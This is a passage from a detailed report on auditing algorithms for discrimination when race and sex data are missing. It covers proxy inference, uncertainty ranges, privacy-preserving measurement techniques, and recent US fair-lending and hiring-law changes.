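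On this basis, 70% of the published ratios could have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all come from one group. When they assumed that those applicants had the same mix of groups as everyone else, the figure fell to 28%. They recommend that auditors also publish selection rates for people without labels, which would narrow the range without reducing anyone's privacy. In the example, if the tool selected 45 of the 100 unlabeled applicants and the white rate were held at 50%, the ratio would have to be between about 0.71 and 1.10.

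Some audits were even less informative. An employer without enough records may use "test data", and DCWP sets no requirements for how that data is produced. Gerchick and colleagues found one audit that used a random number generator to create applicants' scores, and another whose test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate. Employers can also pool their records, so an audit may contain little information about the employer that publishes it.

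DCWP forbids auditors to infer people's race or sex when those data are missing. In practice, it has been unclear how this rule applies. In a summary published by the recruitment-software company HackerRank (2024), an outside auditor reviewed the company's tests of its system for detecting plagiarism in coding assessments. Applicants had not stated their race or sex, so the company inferred both from their names, but 1,053 applicants were still left with no race recorded. The auditor noted that the inferred data would probably count as test data, warned readers about their limits, and gave the system an overall pass.

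The law has been weak in practice. Employers have wide discretion to decide whether it covers their tools, and Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500. In December 2025 the state comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

### Inferring race from names and addresses

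Many auditors have no records of group membership. For example, US law generally forbids lenders from asking about race except for mortgages, so auditors of other loans often estimate it. The usual method in the United States, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines census data on surnames and neighborhoods.

Suppose that 60% of people with an applicant's surname belong to a group, and that 10% of the group's members and 5% of other people live in the applicant's neighborhood. Among 100 people with the surname, 60 are members, of whom 6 live in the neighborhood, and 40 are not, of whom 2 live there. The estimated probability that the applicant is a member is therefore 6 out of 8, or 75%. The estimate would be the same for any rates that make members twice as likely as others to live in the neighborhood.

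The calculation assumes that, within each group, a person's surname is unrelated to where they live. If group members with this surname are unusually rich and avoid the neighborhood, 75% is too high. The census also covers residents in general, not just the loan applicants an auditor wants to know about. Surnames are weak evidence for some groups, since many Black and white Americans share the same ones, and people can take a spouse's name.

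### Why yes-or-no labels distort the gap

If an auditor counts everyone with a probability above 50% as a member and everyone else as a non-member, the answer will be wrong even when the probabilities are correct. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2019) analyzes why this happens.

Suppose 1,000 applicants live in the east of a city, where 80% belong to the group, and 1,000 live in the west, where 20% do. A bank approves 40% of applicants in the east and 60% in the west. With yes-or-no labels, the auditor treats everyone in the east as a member and everyone in the west as a non-member, and reports a gap of 20 points. If the bank treats both groups alike within each area, the true rates are 44% for members and 56% for others, a gap of 12 points. The auditor overestimates the gap because the labels count members in the west, who are approved more often, as non-members.

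Chen and colleagues propose using the probabilities as weights. An applicant from the east then counts as 0.8 of a member and 0.2 of a non-member, and the estimated gap is 12 points. But this is right only if group membership makes no further difference within each area. If the bank also discriminates there, the weighted estimate is too low:

| Treatment within each area | True gap | Estimate with yes-or-no labels | Weighted estimate |
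|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups alike | 12.0 points | 20 points | 12 points |
| Members approved 10 points less often | 18.4 points | 20 points | 12 points |
| Members approved 20 points less often | 24.8 points | 20 points | 12 points |

The estimates are the same in every row because the auditor sees the same data each time, with 40% approved in the east and 60% in the west. So the weighted method misses the kind of discrimination that many audits are meant to detect. When Chen and colleagues tested both methods on mortgage applications, using location to estimate race, yes-or-no labels generally overstated the gap, by an amount that depended heavily on the cutoff, while the weighted method tended to understate it.

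### Reporting a range instead

Several values of the true gap fit the same data, so an auditor can report all of them. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2020) shows that data of this kind generally cannot determine the gap, and explains how to calculate the narrowest range that the data allow.

For the invented city, that range is discouraging. At one extreme, the bank approved all 200 non-members in the east and no members in the west, so members are 60 points behind. At the other, all 400 approvals in the east went to members, as did 200 of the 600 in the west, and members are 20 points ahead. The auditor can't even say which group does better. There are two ways to narrow the range:

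- Better proxies. If 98% of applicants in the east and 2% in the west belonged to the group, members would have to be between 16 and 24 points behind.
- Assumptions. If the auditor is confident that the bank doesn't favor members within either area, members must be at least 12 points behind.

A wide range may disappoint a regulator, but it is more honest than a single figure that depends on an unstated assumption.

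*Beyond Internal Data* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to firms that hold no names or addresses. In its example, a bank knows applicants' savings and occupations but not their ethnicity, while a public census links occupation to ethnicity. The method searches for every combination of savings, occupation and ethnicity that fits both sources, and calculates the gap for each. In 25,000 simulated cases, the resulting range always contained the true value. Averaging the range gave estimates that were right on average but typically off by around 15 percentage points in a single case. The simulations used only three yes-or-no variables, and the computation grows exponentially as more are added.

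### Race and US tax audits

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) doesn't collect data on taxpayers' race or use race to choose whom to audit. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2023) examined about 148 million returns for the tax year 2014 and some 780,000 audits. It estimated each taxpayer's probability of being Black from first name, surname and neighborhood.

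They then estimated the gap in audit rates in two ways. One was the weighted estimate, which is too low if Black taxpayers face more audits than others with the same estimated probability. The other fitted a straight line relating the audit rate to that probability. In the invented city, the share of members is 60 points higher in the east and the approval rate is 20 points lower, so this method divides 20 by 0.6 and gives a gap of 33 points. That is right if area makes no difference within each group, and too high if members and non-members alike do worse in the east. When both kinds of difference exist and point the same way, the true gap lies between the two estimates. The researchers checked this condition for their nationwide estimates using voter records from one state, North Carolina, where people state their race when they register.

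Black taxpayers were audited at 2.9 or 4.7 times the rate of everyone else, depending on the estimate. The gap was about 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points, in a year when the IRS audited roughly 0.5% of returns. The size of the disparity therefore remained quite uncertain, but there was a disparity under both estimates.

Much of the disparity arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-income workers. Black taxpayers are more likely to claim it, but even among claimants, they faced more audits than others. The researchers simulated other ways of choosing returns and found that targeting the largest amounts of unpaid tax would not have led to more audits of Black taxpayers. The disparity grew when they instead aimed to minimize audits that found nothing wrong, or to find wrongly claimed credits rather than all underreported tax. Both aims sound neutral, but they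 favor returns likely to contain some error, even a small one, over returns where much more money may be missing.

In May 2023 the IRS commissioner, Daniel Werfel, told the Senate that the agency's own initial research supported the conclusion that Black taxpayers might face higher audit rates. Later that year the IRS said it would substantially reduce audits focused on the earned income tax credit.

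### Training without any labels

Some researchers have tried to protect groups without knowing or estimating who belongs to them. Their methods aim to improve a system's performance for whoever it currently serves worst.

*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) addresses a problem with systems that retrain on data from their own users. If a text-completion tool works badly for speakers of a minority dialect, some of them stop using it. The next version then learns from even less of their writing and works worse for them.

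Their solution relies on a simple fact. If a group makes up at least a tenth of all users, its average loss, meaning how badly the system performs for its members, can't be higher than the average loss of the worst-served tenth. A developer can therefore protect every group of that size by improving results for the worst-served people, whoever they are. Hashimoto and colleagues use a smoother version of this idea, which trains the system to minimize

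η + C × √(average of max(loss − η, 0)²)

Users whose loss is below the level η add nothing to the average, and squaring gives the most weight to the users with the highest losses. Training also chooses the best value of η. The constant C is larger when the developer wants to protect smaller groups. In a text-completion experiment, the method made minority users more satisfied.

However, the worst-served people may not be a disadvantaged group. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 loan records wrongly state whether the borrower repaid. An accurate model will seem to do badly on exactly those 50, so a method that concentrates on the worst-served 100 could be fitting the model to incorrect records in half of those cases.

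Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020) tried to avoid this in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*. They train a second model to find regions of the data where the first makes many errors, and the first model then gives those regions more weight. Random mistakes in the records form no pattern that the second model can find. On several public datasets, this method improved predictions for the worst-off protected groups and did better than the earlier approach. But it can find a group only if other data reveal who belongs to it, so it depends on the same redundant encoding that makes blindness ineffective.

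*When Fair Classification Meets Noisy Protected Attributes* (Ghosh, Kvitca and Wilson, 2023) compared methods that use protected-group labels with methods that don't, on four real datasets. The methods without labels could sometimes perform about as well, but required care in practice. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) tested methods that normally use labels on US census data. Hiding some or all of the labels during training changed which method an audit recommended in 37.3% of comparisons. Rerunning the whole audit with every label present, but with a different random seed and sample, changed the recommendation in 53.8%.

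That suggests labels may matter less in training than developers fear, but Tomar kept all of them for testing, where they were needed. Separate cutoffs meant to equalize error rates often narrowed a gap by race or sex while lowering accuracy by 13.3 percentage points, both for the whole population and for the worst-served combination of race and sex. An audit that reported only the gap would have shown an improvement and missed the loss of accuracy.

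Methods without labels also do less than their names suggest, because they protect people from inaccurate predictions but not from unequal outcomes. If a model correctly predicts that many members of a group will default, the model's loss on that group is low, so the method leaves its predictions unchanged. The same is true if the recorded outcomes are biased and the model predicts them well.

### When the audited firm chooses the sample

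All of these tests assume that the auditor's data reflect what the system does. A firm that supplies the data has a reason to select records that make it look fair. The bank in the first loan example lends to 50 of 100 people in group A and 20 of 100 in group B. If it left 60 of its group B refusals out of the file, the auditor would see that 20 of 40 people in group B got loans, the same 50% rate as in group A.

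An auditor could notice this crude omission, because group B would make up 29% of the file instead of half. More careful selection is harder to detect. In *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*, Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues (2025) found that a firm that picks its own sample can sometimes make an unfair system look compliant and still pass statistical checks that the sample is representative. They recommend that firms not choose the sample freely, and that auditors be able to see the full data or request more. They also recommend large samples, which leave less room for undetected manipulation.

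New York's rules leave much of this choice to employers. An audit may cover only certain regions or periods, and DCWP asks only that the summary explain why. Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers register an audit with the city before they use a tool, and that the city keep every version in a public archive. This would stop employers from quietly replacing one audit with another, but an inspector would still need the original hiring records to check whether any applicants were missing.

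## The risks of recording membership and the techniques that limit them

The records of race and sex that make audits possible can also harm the people in them, and some governments have used similar records to expel or kill minorities.

### Records that governments turned against minorities

Seltzer and Anderson (2001), in *The Dark Side of Numbers*, list ten cases in which population data contributed to major human rights abuses or officials tried to build systems that made such abuses very likely. Six of the ten are from the Holocaust.

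The Netherlands had an unusually thorough population register, which followed each resident "from cradle to grave". Dutch officials completed it before the German occupation, to simplify local administration and support social research. By early 1941 the head of the registration office had adapted it to create special registers of Jews and Roma, which helped the authorities find people for deportation. About 73% of Dutch Jews died, compared with 40% of Jews in Belgium and 25% in France. The three countries differed in other ways, so these figures do not measure the register's effect. Better evidence comes from within the Netherlands, where Jewish refugees from Germany and elsewhere died at a lower rate than Dutch Jews. Seltzer and Anderson think the best explanation is that many refugees had avoided registration.

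Agents of the US War Department counted the Choctaw in 1830, the Creek in 1833 and the Eastern Cherokee in 1835, in connection with their forced expulsion from lands east of the Mississippi. This kind of abuse doesn't always require names, because soldiers can use a count of a minority's members in one village or city block to decide where to look.

These were mostly government records of whole populations, whereas fairness auditors need labels only for a sample and can delete them afterward. The history is therefore a stronger argument against permanent lists of names than against brief measurement. Refusing to record membership also protects people only partly, because officials can often infer it from other data. But accurate labels make group members easier to find, including people whom officials would miss by inference.

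### Reuse, exposure and wrong categories

A less dramatic but more directly relevant argument against collection by companies is that organizations often find new uses for data after people have handed them over. *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness* (Andrus and Villeneuve, 2022) warns of this risk. In 2019 the US government developed PATTERN, a tool that used prisoners' demographic data and criminal histories to predict reoffending and guide rehabilitation. In March 2020, officials were told to use it to help choose which prisoners to send home during the pandemic.

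People who fear exposure may stop disclosing their group membership. When users of the dating app Grindr learned that it had shared their HIV status with analytics firms, far fewer of them listed their status. If the people most at risk are the most likely to withhold information, an audit will have the least data on the group it is supposed to protect.

The categories can be wrong too. A form that offers only "male" and "female" misdescribes non-binary people. The usual US method of estimating race from names and addresses returns only census categories, so it combines Asian Americans with Pacific Islanders and can hide a disadvantage that affects only some of them. Even an accurate answer may not be the one an auditor needs, because a landlord who discriminates acts on the race he perceives, which can differ from an applicant's own racial identity.

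Not collecting data also causes harm. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, US state and local records often left out patients' race, which largely obscured how vulnerable Black, Indigenous and Latino communities were. Andrus and Villeneuve conclude that the people such data describes should have more control over it, not that nobody should collect it.

### Why companies lack the data

For *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (2020), Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues interviewed 38 people from 26 organizations, mostly technology companies, about using demographic data to detect bias. Almost all said that getting this data was a significant barrier. Nearly every company that collected its own data had its customers' or users' age and gender, but few had data on race outside employment, healthcare and parts of finance.

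The interviewees gave several reasons. Privacy teams, often guided by European rules even in the United States, turned down requests for data that a product did not strictly need. Lawyers worried that finding discrimination without a plan to fix it would expose the company to lawsuits, and other staff feared bad publicity. When one social media platform asked users whether they would share more demographic information to make search results more diverse, most refused, and some wondered what the platform would then stop showing them.

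Many of these interviewees came through the researchers' own professional contacts, so the study is better evidence of what the reasons are than of how common each one is. A newer study, *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), suggests that missing data is only part of the explanation. It draws on interviews with 35 people in and around US lending, including engineers, lawyers and regulators. Everyone who worked for a lender covered by fair-lending law described a dedicated unit for complying with it, and almost all believed they had to test their models. Yet outside mortgages, lenders usually have to estimate race too. Black and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to government examiners, who inspect lenders routinely without waiting for a complaint.

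### Giving the labels to a third party

Veale and Binns (2017), in *Fairer machine learning in the real world*, suggest that a trusted third party could hold the sensitive data so that the company never sees anyone's group membership. A lender, for example, could send its decisions to the third party, which would match them with its own membership records and report the gap between groups. The third party could also help the lender build a fairness constraint into its model.

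This protects applicants from the lender, but the third party can still read every label, and so can anyone who hacks it or takes it over. The Dutch register shows how much a change of government can matter. *Blind Justice* notes that the lender may also have to reveal its model to the third party, even if the model is a trade secret.

### Splitting each label in two

*Blind Justice* proposes a way to use the labels without letting anyone read them. Each applicant splits their label into two numbers, neither of which reveals it alone, and sends one to a regulator and the other to the lender.

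To see how this works, write 1 for a member of the protected group and 0 for anyone else, and imagine a dial that returns to 0 after 99. Farah is a member. She picks a random number, 37, for the regulator, and sends the lender 64, because 37 and 64 add up to 101, which the dial shows as 1. Two other approved applicants do the same:

| | Label | Regulator receives | Lender receives |
|---|---|---|---|
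| Farah | 1 | 37 | 64 |
| Gus | 0 | 82 | 18 |
| Hana | 1 | 5 | 96 |
| Total on the dial | 2 | 24 | 78 |

The regulator and the lender each add up their own column and share only the totals. The totals, 24 and 78, add up to 102, which wraps around the dial to 2, the number of approved members. Neither column reveals anything by itself, because every number on the dial is equally likely whatever the label. The real system uses a dial with 2^64 positions and more complex calculations, which also keep the lender's model secret from the regulator.

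The same technique can train a fair model or certify an existing one. On five real datasets, certification took less than a second on a laptop, and training took between 1 and 111 minutes. A dishonest lender could still get one model certified and use another. The regulator therefore keeps a digital fingerprint of the certified model, and an applicant can ask for a check that the certified model would have made the same decision. This catches the lender only if an applicant asks and the two models give that applicant different decisions.

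The labels stay secret only if the regulator and the lender do not combine their numbers. The lender can also guess membership from an applicant's other data unless the system hides those too, which about doubles the computation. Audit results can also reveal membership. If an audit counts 2 members among the approved applicants, and a repeat audit with one more approval counts 3, the new person must be a member. Encryption does not prevent this, so rules on minimum group sizes and repeated audits have to.

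The Boston Women's Workforce Council already uses this kind of computation to measure pay gaps by gender and race, as He, Jahangirirad and colleagues (2026) note in *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data*. In the hiring system they describe, a third party collects each applicant's label before splitting it, so applicants have to trust that party more than they would if they split the labels themselves.

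He and colleagues also surveyed 833 job seekers in Europe. When asked directly what mattered, participants emphasized risks, such as which information they would have to share and how the system would protect it. When choosing between concrete proposals, they gave more weight to the fairness goal and to payment. They trusted research centers more than commercial companies. The choices were hypothetical, but they suggest that an employer should explain the audit's purpose as well as how the encryption works.

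### Randomizing the answers

A simpler method makes each recorded answer unreliable. Suppose a lender asks 10,000 applicants whether they belong to a protected group. Each applicant secretly flips a coin. If it lands heads, they answer truthfully. If it lands tails, they flip again and say yes for heads or no for tails. A member therefore says yes 75% of the time and a non-member 25% of the time, so nobody who sees a yes can be sure that the applicant is a member.

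The lender can still recover the group's size. If 2,000 applicants are members, about 1,500 of them say yes, as do about 2,000 of the 8,000 others. That is 35% of all applicants, and

true share = (share who say yes − 0.25) / 0.5 = (0.35 − 0.25) / 0.5 = 20%

The same correction recovers approval rates. Suppose the lender approves 40% of members and 60% of others, or 5,600 people in all. About 1,800 of the approved applicants say yes. Random answers alone would produce 1,400 yeses, a quarter of 5,600, so the number of approved members is (1,800 − 1,400) / 0.5 = 800, or 40% of the 2,000 members. Without the correction, an auditor would compare a 51% approval rate among those who said yes with 58% among those who said no, and report a gap of 7 points instead of 20.

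This is local differential privacy, in which the noise protects each answer before anyone combines it with others. The number ε sets the strength of the protection, and a yes is at most e^ε times as likely from a member as from a non-member. With the coins the ratio is 3, so ε is about 1.1. An ε of 4.5 allows a ratio of 90, and people then answer truthfully about 99% of the time. The table shows the margin of error for the 20-point gap:

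| Members among 10,000 applicants | Exact labels | ε = 4.5 | ε = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | ±2.4 points | ±2.5 points | ±6 points |
| 1,000 | ±3.2 points | ±3.4 points | ±10 points |
| 500 | ±4.4 points | ±5 points | ±19 points |
| 100 | ±10 points | ±15 points | no usable estimate |

The coin flips reduce accuracy most for small groups. Halving a group's size makes the error about 1.4 times as large with exact labels, but nearly twice as large with the coin flips, because non-members still produce thousands of false yeses however few members there are. With only 100 members, even the estimate of the group's size would typically be off by about 87 people.

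Setting ε to 4.5 is far more accurate than using the coins but protects people much less. If 20% of applicants are members, someone who steals the file can infer that an applicant with a recorded yes has a 43% chance of being a member when the coins are used, and a 96% chance when ε is 4.5.

If applicants trust an organization with their true answers, it can instead add noise once, to the published total. With ε at 1.1, the count of members would then typically be off by about one person instead of 87. However, research cited by He and colleagues found that noisy totals gave reliable fairness measurements with 1,000 people when ε was about 0.5, but needed more than 5,000 when it was about 0.05.

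Noise can also change how a model treats groups. Ghoukasian and Asoodeh (2025), in *Optimal Fairness under Local Differential Privacy*, review evidence that models trained with noise added by a central data holder can become less accurate for minorities. But randomizing only the group labels can make a model's decisions more equal with little loss of accuracy, and they design noise to do this. Part of the improvement they aim for is in the training data, where scrambled labels make groups look more alike, just as they shrank the lender's gap from 20 points to 7. That may help to train a fairer model, but an auditor has to correct for this effect to measure the true gap.

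### What companies have built

*Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) explains how LinkedIn combines several of these techniques to check its ranking systems for racial bias. About 6% of its US members have stated their race in a voluntary survey. LinkedIn randomizes their answers with ε at 4.5, which changes about 5% of them to another of the six categories. It combines the randomized answers with race probabilities estimated from members' surnames and locations, and never assigns anyone a single race.

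One team at LinkedIn holds these probabilities, and another holds the results of the ranking system under test. The teams encrypt their data, match members without revealing their identities, and calculate a weighted average for each group. Only the averages are decrypted, and the teams delete the individual data after each test.

In a system that ranks members, Osoba and colleagues found no sign among the top six positions that Black, Hispanic and Native American members were ranked lower or higher than their relevance justified. In a system that recommends items, they found no statistically significant difference in the quality of the recommendations shown to different groups.

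In a test on artificial data, the encrypted calculation matched the known answers to within 0.0003. This shows that the arithmetic works, but not that the estimates of race are right. Many members have names and locations that suggest no particular group, which pushes the measured gaps toward zero, and LinkedIn's margins of error do not include errors in the estimates of race. The company also reports a disparity only when the groups' margins of error do not overlap, a strict standard that can miss real differences. These limits weaken the findings as evidence of fairness.

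In the recommendation test, every group's quality score was also below 80% of the score for all users. The people tested evidently differed from users in general, probably because LinkedIn had excluded residents of some states with stricter privacy laws and everyone outside the United States.

Osoba and colleagues compare their system with two earlier ones:

| | Airbnb | Meta | LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
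| What it measures | Gaps in accepted bookings | Fairness in who sees advertisements | Fairness of rankings and recommendations |
| Source of race data | Estimates by an outside party | Names and locations | Names, locations and a voluntary survey |
| Main protection | Altering records so that nobody stands out | Noise added to totals | Encryption, and noise added to survey answers |
| Outside organization | Yes | Yes | No |

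LinkedIn adds noise to protect survey answers at an earlier stage than Meta, which adds noise to totals. But LinkedIn runs both sides of its calculation, so users have to trust the company to keep them separate. The encryption protects better against a curious employee or a thief than against the company's management.

Companies also differ in how much they involve their users. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (2024) reports that Meta and LinkedIn invite users to identify themselves, that Apple has analyzed demographic data on people's own devices, and that many platforms choose not to ask. People who answer a survey at least know that the company wants the information. A company can estimate users' race without their participation, so they may not know about it unless the company tells them. Facebook faced a backlash when users learned that it had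 inferred their "ethnic affinity".

### What privacy techniques leave unsolved

Protecting small groups' data can make it harder to protect them from discrimination. When LinkedIn tested its member rankings, it combined Black, Hispanic and Native American members into one group because comparing all six categories would have required much more data. If the system had ranked Black members too low and Hispanic members too high, the combined result might have looked fair. *Blind Justice* reports a similar difficulty in training a model on a dataset with seven protected traits, one of which applied to only 10 people. Fairness constraints on all seven tended to make the model predict the same outcome for everyone.

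Encryption also does not correct poorly chosen categories. The six categories that LinkedIn uses do not include a separate one for people of Middle Eastern descent, so a calculation that uses them will misclassify these people even if it keeps their data perfectly secret. The US government added such a category to its standards in 2024, but federal agencies have until March 2029 to adopt it.

Andrus and Villeneuve propose giving people more control over their data through cooperatives or trusts that would manage it, choose the categories and decide which questions to investigate. Encryption does not provide this control. Some Indigenous tribes have used their own data collection to reject outside definitions of membership based on "blood quantum". But a trust can make mistakes, and people who need money may be the most willing to sell their data to one. Companies have little reason to work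 with such organizations unless the law or public pressure compels them.

Finally, a company can measure a gap and do nothing about it. Some of the practitioners Andrus and colleagues interviewed had to show that a fairness project would improve business results, and might have to abandon it if they could not. A company that controls both the data and the definition of fairness can also choose a definition that its system already meets. Even in lending, where examiners make testing routine, Black and colleagues found that the practical effect of testing often depended on how well fairness teams could deal with competing business incentives. Examiners should therefore ask both whether a lender ran a test and what it changed afterward.

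## United States law on collecting and using group membership

US lenders that want to test for bias face conflicting laws. The ban on disparate treatment limits how they may use data on race and sex, and credit regulations mostly forbid them to ask applicants for it. Yet under disparate-impact law, lenders have been held responsible for unjustified gaps between groups, which they cannot detect without this data or an estimate of it. Since April 2025 the federal government has been abandoning disparate-impact enforcement, but it has kept the ban on asking applicants for the data.

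### What lenders may ask

Congress banned credit discrimination by sex and marital status in the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, and added race, color, religion, national origin and age in 1976. Regulation B, which implements the act, forbids lenders to ask about an applicant's race, color, religion, national origin or sex. This is blindness written into law. The main exceptions are:

- Mortgages. A lender must ask people who want to buy or refinance their main home about their ethnicity, race and sex. They may decline, but if they apply in person, the lender then has to record its own impression from their appearance or surname.
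- Self-tests. A lender may ask in order to check its own compliance with the act.
- Official orders. A lender may collect the data if a court or an enforcement agency requires it, and state attorneys general count as enforcement agencies.
- Special purpose credit programs. A lender that reserves a program for a particular group may ask whether applicants belong to it.

Regulators and plaintiffs generally can't obtain the results of a lender's self-test if the lender corrects any likely violation. But this protection covers only tests that create new information, such as a survey of applicants. Most lenders outside the mortgage business test for bias by estimating race from the names and addresses in their loan files, which the protection doesn't cover.

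| Kind of credit | Does the lender ask about race and sex? | How to compare groups |
|---|---|---|
| Mortgage on a main home | Yes, it must | Applicants' own answers, much of them in public data |
| Small-business loan | Larger lenders must from 2028 | Business owners' own answers |
| Credit card, car loan or personal loan | No, apart from the exceptions above | Mostly estimates from names and addresses |

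Researchers can therefore use mortgage data to answer questions that they can't answer with other lending data. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) cites evidence that as of 2023 lenders still refused mortgages to applicants of color more often than to white applicants, regardless of credit score, income and loan size. This gap doesn't prove discrimination, because lenders may have considered other relevant facts. For credit cards, researchers would have to estimate the gap before debating its cause.

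### The credit rule of April 2026

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which has been responsible for Regulation B since 2011, removed disparate-impact liability from the regulation in April 2026. The new rule has been in force since 21 July. According to the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the bureau received about 64,500 comments on its proposal and adopted it unchanged.

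From 1977, the regulation stated that Congress intended an "effects test", another name for disparate impact, to apply to credit. It now states that the act provides for no such test.

The CFPB argues mainly that the credit law has no phrase referring to consequences. In 2015 the Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act partly because that law does have such a phrase, about making a home "unavailable" to someone. The previous reading, that the credit law also allows these claims, relied on congressional reports from the 1970s, one of which named the leading disparate-impact case as a guide. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, replies in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that regulators of both parties held the previous reading for 50 years and that Congress amended the credit law several times without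 rejecting it.

In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel sided with the CFPB in *Whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act Creates Disparate-Impact Liability*. In 2018 the same office had informally advised that the old view was reasonable. Courts then deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, but the Supreme Court ended that deference in 2024. Courts therefore don't have to defer to the CFPB's new reading either, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether the Act creates disparate-impact liability.

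The office's lawyers also argue that discriminating against someone normally requires "an awareness of difference". On that view, knowing group membership is part of the offense, so a lender that avoids learning its applicants' race has a stronger defense. Proxies are a partial exception, because under both the opinion and the new rule, a lender discriminates if it deliberately uses a neutral criterion as a stand-in for a protected trait. This covers a bank that refuses to lend in a neighborhood because of who lives there. It probably doesn't cover a learning algorithm that gives the same neighborhood a low score without anyone at the bank noticing the connection, one of the dangers Dwork and colleagues described in 2012.

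The rule also makes online steering, the practice that prompted the 2012 paper, harder to challenge. Regulation B's ban on discouraging applicants used to cover any act or practice that could discourage people from applying because of a protected trait. The ban now covers only words and images, and encouraging one group no longer counts as discouraging others. NCLC expects more lenders to show their best offers to selected audiences, although other civil rights laws still forbid deliberate exclusion by race.

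### Credit programs for particular groups

Special purpose credit programs were the clearest case in which US credit law let a lender use group membership in the decision itself. A for-profit lender could reserve a program for a racial group or for women if, under its usual standards, it would probably have refused them credit or offered them worse terms.

For-profit lenders may no longer use race, color, national origin or sex as a condition of eligibility for special purpose credit programs. According to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* (2026), they can still use religion, marital status, age or income from public assistance, but they must provide evidence that the people a program serves would not receive such credit without it. Showing that those people would receive credit on worse terms is no longer enough. The old conditions still apply to programs run by nonprofit organizations or authorized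 by law.

Other federal support for these programs has ended. In June the CFPB withdrew a 2020 advisory on how to set them up (Law360, *CFPB Scraps 'Outdated' Credit Access Program Guidelines*). In August seven agencies rescinded 2022 guidance that encouraged lenders to offer them (Volkova, 2026, *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance*).

The CFPB did not change the general ban on asking about race and sex, as NCLC notes. One exception to the ban will apply less often in practice, because for-profit lenders that can't reserve a program for women no longer have that reason to ask whether an applicant is a woman. The ban is still the main obstacle to measuring gaps between groups, and the CFPB has removed one reason to measure them.

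### Data on small-business loans

In 2010 Congress ordered lenders to collect data on applications from small businesses, including the race and sex of their owners. The CFPB issued detailed rules in 2023 and narrowed them in 2026:

| | 2023 rule | 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Lenders covered | At least 100 small-business loans a year | At least 1,000 a year |
| Businesses covered | Revenue up to $5 million | Revenue up to $1 million |
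| Price of the loan | Required | Dropped |
| Reasons for refusal | Required | Dropped |

Lenders that reach the threshold in both 2026 and 2027 must start collecting data on 1 January 2028. The data will show whether these lenders approve Black-owned businesses less often than white-owned ones, but not whether the Black-owned businesses they approve pay higher interest. It will also omit the reasons for refusal, so it will be harder to tell whether weaker finances explain a gap in approval rates. KPMG says the CFPB removed provisions against discouraging applicants from answering, so more of the data on group membership may be missing.

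### The Federal Trade Commission's retreat

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) also enforces the credit law, and had brought disparate-impact cases against car dealers. In August 2026 it announced that it would bring no more such cases in any field, though it will still pursue lenders that discriminate intentionally. Both commissioners voted for the change. After reviewing past decisions based on statistical evidence, the FTC also modified some of the obligations it had imposed on two dealer groups, Napleton and Passport, and on a person formerly associated with a third.

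The *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims* calls the usual method of estimating race from surnames and addresses "dodgy". These estimates do have serious errors. But outside mortgages, Regulation B generally prevents lenders from asking borrowers their race, and the FTC does not propose to change that. Without either the estimates or borrowers' own answers, there is almost no way to find out whether car loans cost Black borrowers more.

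### Lawsuits and state law

Two lawsuits seek to overturn the CFPB's April rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance filed the first in Washington, D.C., in May 2026. It argues that the rule conflicts with the credit law, that the bureau allowed only 32 days for comments and answered them inadequately, and that the bureau's acting director lacked the authority to issue it. The alliance did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case.

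On 29 October the National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations filed the second lawsuit against the CFPB's fair lending rule, in Massachusetts. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* described the suit as widening an ongoing legal battle. Neither case had overturned the rule by then.

Mortgage borrowers can still bring disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. The federal housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its own regulation on such claims, but a repeal could not undo the Supreme Court's 2015 ruling that the Act allows them. For other loans, borrowers have to either persuade a court to reject the CFPB's reading or rely on state law.

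Several states are moving in the opposite direction from the federal government. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that a disparate impact may violate state law, and Maryland added protection against discriminatory effects to its fair housing laws in May 2026, according to NCLC. In September, *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement* (Place, 2026) reported that California's legislators had passed a bill to let the state step up its enforcement. States may also be able to obtain better data, since Regulation B lets a lender collect group membership when a state attorney general requires it.

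These efforts face a political risk. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *When Machines Discriminate* (2026) warns that President Trump has been pressing Congress to override state laws on AI, which could weaken state rules on automated decisions in particular.

### Hiring tests and Ricci v. DeStefano

Employment law took almost the opposite approach to records. In 1978, four federal agencies adopted guidelines under which employers should keep records of how their selection procedures affect each race, sex and ethnic group. The same guidelines contain the four-fifths rule.

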